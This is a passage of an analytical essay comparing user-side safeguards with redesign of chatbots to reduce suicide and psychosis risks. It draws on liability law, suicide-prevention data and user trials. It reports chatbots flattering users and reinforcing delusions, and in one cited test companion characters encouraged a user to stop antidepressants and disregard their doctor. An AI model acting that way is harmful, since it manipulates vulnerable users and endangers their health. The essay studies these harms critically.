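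It would also be hard to measure, because suicide is rare. If one user in 10,000 died by suicide each year and a safer model prevented a tenth of those deaths, a trial would need about 15 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ChatGPT has enough users for this, but OpenAI does not generally learn when one of them dies. Researchers would have to link accounts to death records, which many users would consider a serious intrusion.

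Companies could measure more common outcomes much sooner. They already release new versions to some users before others, so they could compare how many people in each group opened a helpline chat, or ask volunteers a week later about their suicidal thoughts and whether they had told anyone. Choosing the early group at random would make the comparison fair, and nobody would wait longer for a safer model than they do in a normal release.

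## Can measures around the user make up for an unsafe system?

Even the newest models still make mistakes, and many people use older ones. Crisis lines, warnings and chosen contacts could make up for some of those faults. Arguments about how far they can do so often run three claims together:

- User-side measures help some people.
- User-side measures lower the total harm.
- User-side measures make redesign unnecessary.

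Measures around the user probably help some people. Young people in Ireland, for example, have contacted a messaging service because a chatbot referred them to it. But nobody has counted the people these measures hurt, such as a user who stops confiding in anyone after a stock reply, so we don't know whether they lower total harm. Even if they do, redesign would be unnecessary only if the remaining harm were too small to matter, or if redesign couldn't reduce it at a reasonable cost.

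Suppose a chatbot contributes to 100 serious harms a year. Banners and alerts prevent 15 of these and cause three new ones, which leaves 88. The measures help 15 people and cut total harm by 12%. But if retraining the model would prevent another 50 harms at modest cost, the company should still retrain it.

Few people openly argue that redesign is unnecessary, and OpenAI describes its alerts as one of several layers of protection. The idea matters more in practice, when a company responds to a complaint about its model by citing the number of referrals it has made, or when a law requires a banner and leaves the rest to the company.

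### When safeguards fail together

Layers of protection work well together only when they catch one another's mistakes. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 dangerous conversations a year, and the model's own caution and a separate filter each miss 10% of them. The model then mishandles 1,000. If the misses are independent, the filter catches 900 of those, and the remaining 100, or 1% of the total, get past both.

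Suppose 1,000 of those conversations are very long. If both safeguards work well in short conversations but fail in nearly all the long ones, they miss almost the same 1,000 conversations, and close to 10% get past both. The table shows how quickly the benefit of layering safeguards disappears. In every row, each safeguard misses 1,000 conversations, and the two safeguards' misses are independent of each other among the long conversations and among the short ones.

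| Long conversations among each safeguard's 1,000 misses | Conversations that get past two safeguards | Conversations that get past three |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no worse than short ones) | 100 (1.0%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| 500 | 278 (2.8%) | 127 (1.3%) |
| 980 | 960 (9.6%) | 941 (9.4%) |

In the last row, adding a third safeguard with the same weakness stops only 19 more conversations. If a company tested each safeguard separately, each would catch 90% of dangerous conversations in all three rows. To tell the rows apart, the company would have to run every safeguard on the same conversations, including long ones, and count how many got past all of them.

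The model and the filter are likely to share weaknesses. Dohnány and colleagues note that training and testing both depend on how well their examples cover real conversations. Machine-learning systems work most reliably on material that resembles their training data, and they may do worse with the unusual ways of communicating that some mental illnesses produce. Both the model and the filter could therefore fail when a person's psychosis makes their messages hard to follow.

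The user's own judgement is also a safeguard, and a bad conversation can weaken it. In the Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026), testers posed as a companion chatbot user who wanted to stop taking antidepressants. The chatbots discouraged this at first, but two characters later supported it and offered to supervise. One also encouraged the user to disregard their doctor. A real patient who followed this advice would have lost the doctor's protection as well as the chatbot's.

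*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of mental health harm that people linked to chatbots. Of these, 40.5% involved loss of insight (no longer recognising that one is ill) and 15.7% involved loss of sleep. Warnings and break reminders rely on users still being able to doubt their own judgement, so they are likely to fail in many of the conversations where the model is also failing.

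Safeguards are much more valuable when they fail for different reasons. A daily time limit doesn't need to recognise danger, because it only counts minutes. A sister can notice that someone hasn't slept without being part of the conversation. ChatGPT's trusted contacts have only part of this advantage, because the contact hears nothing until an automated system detects a risk.

### How workplace safety ranks protections

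Safety specialists have long had to choose between removing a hazard and asking people to protect themselves from it. The CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the main US public-health agency, ranks five kinds of workplace protection by how effective they generally are. The last column of the table gives rough equivalents for chatbots.

| Rank | In a workplace | For a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
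| 1. Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Withdraw a model or feature |
| 2. Substitution | Use a safer chemical | Replace a sycophantic model with a better one |
| 3. Engineering controls | Put a barrier between workers and the hazard | Block a harmful reply before the user sees it |
| 4. Administrative controls | Train workers and give them rest breaks | Give users warnings, advice and break reminders |
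| 5. Personal protective equipment | Supply gloves and respirators | Let users name a trusted contact or write an advance statement |

The top three rank higher because they require little effort from the people at risk. Most developer-level fixes have the same advantage over user-side measures. Training, rest breaks and protective equipment need continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. A supervisor can check that everyone is wearing a respirator, but nobody checks whether a person alone with a chatbot has acted on a reminder. User-side measures may therefore be even weaker for chatbots than their equivalents are in a factory.

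However, a low rank doesn't make a measure optional. Employers must supply protective equipment while developing better controls, and whenever those controls can't reduce the danger enough. By the same reasoning, a company should offer a crisis line today even if it expects to release a safer model next month. The CDC also tells employers to check whether a substitute creates new risks, and OpenAI's April 2025 update shows that chatbots need the same check.

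The comparison works less well for people who get something they need from the hazard. A toxic solvent gives a worker no comfort, so replacing it involves only expense and inconvenience, but the same chatbot may both comfort and endanger a lonely user, and withdrawing it could leave them with nobody to talk to. The ranking also comes from physical workplaces, and nobody has tested whether it holds for conversations.

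### Whether a warning can excuse a dangerous design

American courts have had to decide whether a company can sell a dangerous product if it warns people about the danger. They often consult the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under a comment in the 1965 Restatement (Second), a seller could assume that people would read and follow a warning, so a product that was safe for anyone who followed its warning was not defective.

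The Restatement (Third) rejected that approach in 1998. Under section 2, comment l, a maker who can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so if a warning would leave much of the risk in place. Warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". The comment gives three reasons why warnings fail: users may not receive them, pay attention to them, or be motivated to follow them. All three could easily apply to someone in despair.

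The Texas Supreme Court adopted the newer approach in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim when the tyre exploded and injured him. A prominent label warned against this combination and showed a worker flying through the air, but Martinez thought the rim was 16 inches. Goodrich argued that the tyre was safe for anyone who obeyed the label.

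The court upheld the jury's finding that the tyre was defective. A stronger design had been available for years, competitors were using it, and Goodrich adopted it the year after making Martinez's tyre. At the trial, a Goodrich engineer agreed that people may miss a warning but will always encounter the design.

Under the newer rule, warnings are still one factor for a jury to weigh, and they are normally enough when no safer design is reasonable. The court also accepted that a company should not be liable for rejecting an alternative that would be at least as dangerous in other ways. This matters for the hard stop, which would prevent some harmful replies but might leave suicidal people without support.

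Newer models that rarely reinforce delusions are better evidence that a safer design is possible, but a family suing over a death in early 2025 would probably have to show that such a design was feasible at the time.

Some courts also still apply the older rule. In *Remove Child Before Washing*, Moore and Lewis (2021) describe a jet ski case in which a federal appeals court, applying South Carolina law, held that an adequate warning defeated a claim of defective design. They argue that the court overlooked an earlier state supreme court decision that adopted the newer test.

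All of this helps chatbot users only if courts treat chatbots as products, which OpenAI disputes. Liability rules also determine who pays for an injury, and they are not evidence about which measures prevent the most harm. A crisis referral offers more than a warning label, which can't treat an injury, because a counsellor can help with distress that the chatbot didn't cause.

### Barriers, signs and telephones

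Research on suicide prevention offers a comparison measured in deaths. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Jane Pirkis and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies on preventing suicide at places where it had happened repeatedly. Restricting access, usually with physical barriers, was followed by about 91% fewer suicides a year. Signs and telephones that encouraged people to seek help were followed by 51% fewer, and measures that made it more likely for another person to step in, such as patrols, by 47% fewer.

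Both sides can use these results. Barriers were much more effective, and they work without the person at risk having to do anything. But signs and telephones appeared to prevent about half of the deaths, far more than a sceptic about crisis lines might expect. If crisis referrals in chatbots worked even half as well, it would be a serious mistake to remove them while waiting for better models.

The figure for signs and telephones is uncertain, with a plausible range of 17% to 71%. Some places introduced several measures at once, so their effects are hard to separate. Authorities also tend to act after an unusually bad period, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. The studies counted deaths at particular places, so they could miss people who went elsewhere.

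A barrier physically stops anyone who reaches it, while a better model only changes what a person reads, and that person can open another app. The 91% figure is therefore no guide to what retraining could achieve. The 51% figure does not apply to banners either, because standing beside a crisis telephone is very different from scrolling past a number in a chat.

### Whether individual remedies weaken support for reform

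A measure that helps some users could still do harm overall if it made companies or lawmakers less willing to fix the system. Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, make this argument about public policy in general. Both are behavioural scientists who long supported "nudges", small changes that steer individuals towards better choices. They now think this work drew attention away from changes to rules and institutions, such as taxes and regulation.

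They first argue that nudges achieve little. Two large American nudge units ran 126 trials with 23 million people, and the average effect was 1.4%, compared with 8.7% for nudges in academic journals. Most of the difference arose because journals tend to publish successful trials.

Nudges may also crowd out better policies. In experiments that Chater and Loewenstein cite, people who heard about a green-energy nudge became less supportive of a carbon tax. Their support rose when they learned how little the nudge would achieve. In a Japanese study, households asked to list their own energy-saving actions were also less supportive of such a tax. Chater and Loewenstein add that companies have promoted individual remedies for decades while lobbying against regulation. A chatbot company that earns more from longer conversations could have a similar reason to prefer reminders over time limits.

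In *i-Frame interventions enhance s-frame interventions*, Zhao and Chen (2023) reply that there is no solid evidence of a general conflict between helping individuals and changing systems. Some reviews find that one environmentally friendly action leads to others more often than it discourages them. Systemic changes can also fail without help for individuals. For example, Vancouver banned food waste from ordinary bins in 2015, but residents kept putting it in them. Clearer signs and compost bins closer to people's doors increased composting.

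Another of their examples, England's charge for plastic bags, is less convincing. The charge increased public support for other environmental charges, but it was compulsory, so it looks more like a systemic change than a nudge.

*Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether focusing on individual measures crowds out support for systemic ones, using about 1,200 people in Iran and Australia. Some rated mostly or only individual measures, such as lifestyle changes, while others rated mostly or only government policies. Support for systemic policies was similar either way. This counts against a large, automatic crowding-out effect, though a few minutes of rating policies may not reproduce the effect of years of corporate advertising.

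None of these experiments involved chatbots, and recent American legislation is consistent with both sides. California's lawmakers dropped independent audits from their 2025 bill but kept the crisis referral, much as Chater and Loewenstein might have predicted. But in 2026, California and New York both passed much stricter laws. The earlier measures evidently didn't prevent reform, although it might have come sooner without them.

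Chater and Loewenstein want to keep individual measures, and they accept that some systemic policies fail or backfire. They also warn that relying on randomised trials favours nudges, because researchers can rarely give half a population a different system. This is less of a problem for chatbots, because a company can test a redesign on some of its users first.

### What happens when people use chatbots less, or use different ones

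The case for redesign also depends on how much harm chatbots cause. If most people who reach a crisis while using a chatbot would have reached it anyway, even a perfect redesign would prevent only a small share of those crises.

The most direct test of ordinary use is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026). They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, and enforced this by blocking more than thirty assistants. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 of a standard deviation, and spent time with more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 of a standard deviation. But the researchers found no significant effect on participants' emotional state or broader well-being.

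Chatbots therefore seem to do a small amount of social harm even to people who mainly use them for practical tasks, as 84.4% of these participants did. The result provides little evidence about people in crisis, because only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably ruled out some of those most attached to it.

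Trials of chatbots have found mixed effects. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who used a companion chatbot for three weeks were no more or less lonely than people who played word games. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, an app built to support well-being. Students with access to it had more positive moods, and their loneliness fell faster than other students' did, but the app had no effect on negative moods such as depression and anxiety.

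A chatbot's design can make a difference. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken its relationship-seeking behavior. In one of two trials, 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of the model every weekday for four weeks.

The warmer versions left people about six points sadder at the end of conversations, on a 100-point scale, than the colder versions did. People initially found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging, but that gap shrank to four. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, so a company could not rely on removing only the most extreme behaviour.

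*Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) describes another trial, in which people spent three weeks using chatbots that differed in how sycophantic they were. Those who used the more sycophantic ones became less satisfied with their in-person contact and were more likely to return to the chatbot. These two experiments are the best evidence in this group for developer-level fixes, because the researchers changed the chatbot itself and found that users' feelings changed as a result.

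The two trials by Kirk and colleagues don't come close to showing that redesign prevents suicide. A disaster that happens to one user in 10,000 probably wouldn't occur among their 3,534 participants, and giving suicidal people a dangerous chatbot to test whether redesign helps would be unethical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes the small samples and the lack of long-term studies.

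*Living with AI Companions* (2026) measured people's use of social chatbots twice. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users had less contact with other people. But these are associations, so something else, such as a bereavement, could have led people both to rely on a chatbot and to feel worse.

### How common chatbot-linked delusions are

No one has a reliable count of people whose delusions were caused by a chatbot. The most systematic public attempt is *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He asked 4,156 readers whether they or anyone close to them had shown signs of psychosis linked to AI, and they reported 77 cases. He assumed that each reader was close to about 150 people, which gives one case per 8,000, and rounded this to about one in 10,000 a year.

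To check the method, Alexander asked his readers how many people close to them were identical twins or were named Michael, and both results came close to the known rates. This supports the arithmetic, but the survey could still miss delusions, which people can hide from their friends much more easily than a name.

He could classify 60 of the cases from readers' descriptions:

- In 19, the person already had a psychotic illness.
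- In another 19, they had a major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories.
- In 16, they had picked up strange ideas but otherwise remained mostly normal.
- In six, they had no known risk factor and appeared to have become fully psychotic.

Counting only the last group gives a rate of about one in 100,000 a year. For a chatbot with 1.2 billion users, that would be 12,000 people a year, or 120,000 at the looser rate. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because his readers are unusual and the survey dates from 2025, before models became much less likely to reinforce delusions.

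OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users, or seven in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That is several times Alexander's looser rate for a whole year, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI counted everyone who showed possible signs, including people who would have been ill without ChatGPT. Blaming ChatGPT for every case would greatly exaggerate the harm, though it could have worsened some illnesses it didn't cause.

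The 185 reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* look quite different from Alexander's cases. Only 5.9% mentioned earlier psychosis, and 44.9% suggested a new mental illness. People may be more likely to report a case when the illness seems new, and a report that doesn't mention earlier illness doesn't rule it out. The reports show what can happen to chatbot users but not how often.

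Researchers outside the companies have little to work with beyond publicly reported cases. Wong reports in *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* that a team at MIT had no access to company data, so it simulated more than 2,000 scenarios based on 18 such cases. Simulations can show how a chatbot might make someone worse, but not how many people it has harmed.

### People who were already at risk

People who are lonely, sleepless or developing psychosis may turn to chatbots because of those problems, which makes chatbots look more harmful than they are. Suppose chatbots make no one lonely, and 2,000 of a town's 10,000 people are already lonely. If a tenth of the lonely people and a hundredth of everyone else became heavy chatbot users, 200 of the 280 heavy users (71%) would be lonely, compared with 20% of the town.

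Real surveys have the same problem. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) cites research that links intensive use to lower well-being, particularly among people with little offline support. The chatbot may be harming those people most, or they may have turned to it because they were already struggling. Both could be true of the same person, since someone who starts chatting because they can't sleep may then stay up even later because of it.

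A chatbot can still harm someone who was already ill. If a man with schizophrenia is coping well until a chatbot spends a month agreeing that his neighbours are spying on him, the chatbot has harmed him even though it did not cause his schizophrenia. In Alexander's sample, 38 of the 60 people had an earlier psychotic illness or a major risk factor. A company that knows such people use its product has more reason to make it safe for them.

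### What a perfect model could not do

The strongest case for user-side measures would hold even if chatbots were safe. If a model never flattered anyone, never gave a dangerous reply and stayed just as careful after 500 messages, people would still come to it after a bereavement, in debt or during a depressive illness. If chatbots caused a tenth of the crises that people bring to them, a perfect model would prevent only that tenth. Of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users who showed signs of suicidal planning or intent each week in 2025, more than a million would still have been in crisis.

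Measures around the user would remain useful however good the model became. Some users in distress would still need things that no conversation can provide, such as medication, a safe place to sleep or somebody to stay with them overnight. Even a perfect model would have only the information its users gave it. A friend might see that someone had stopped eating, and a patient's advance statement might record that an interest in hidden messages was an early sign of relapse.

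This is a good reason to pay for crisis services and make them easy to reach. People would need these services even if every model were safe, but having them doesn't excuse an unsafe model. Better models could also make referrals more useful, for instance by asking people who turn down outside help what is stopping them.
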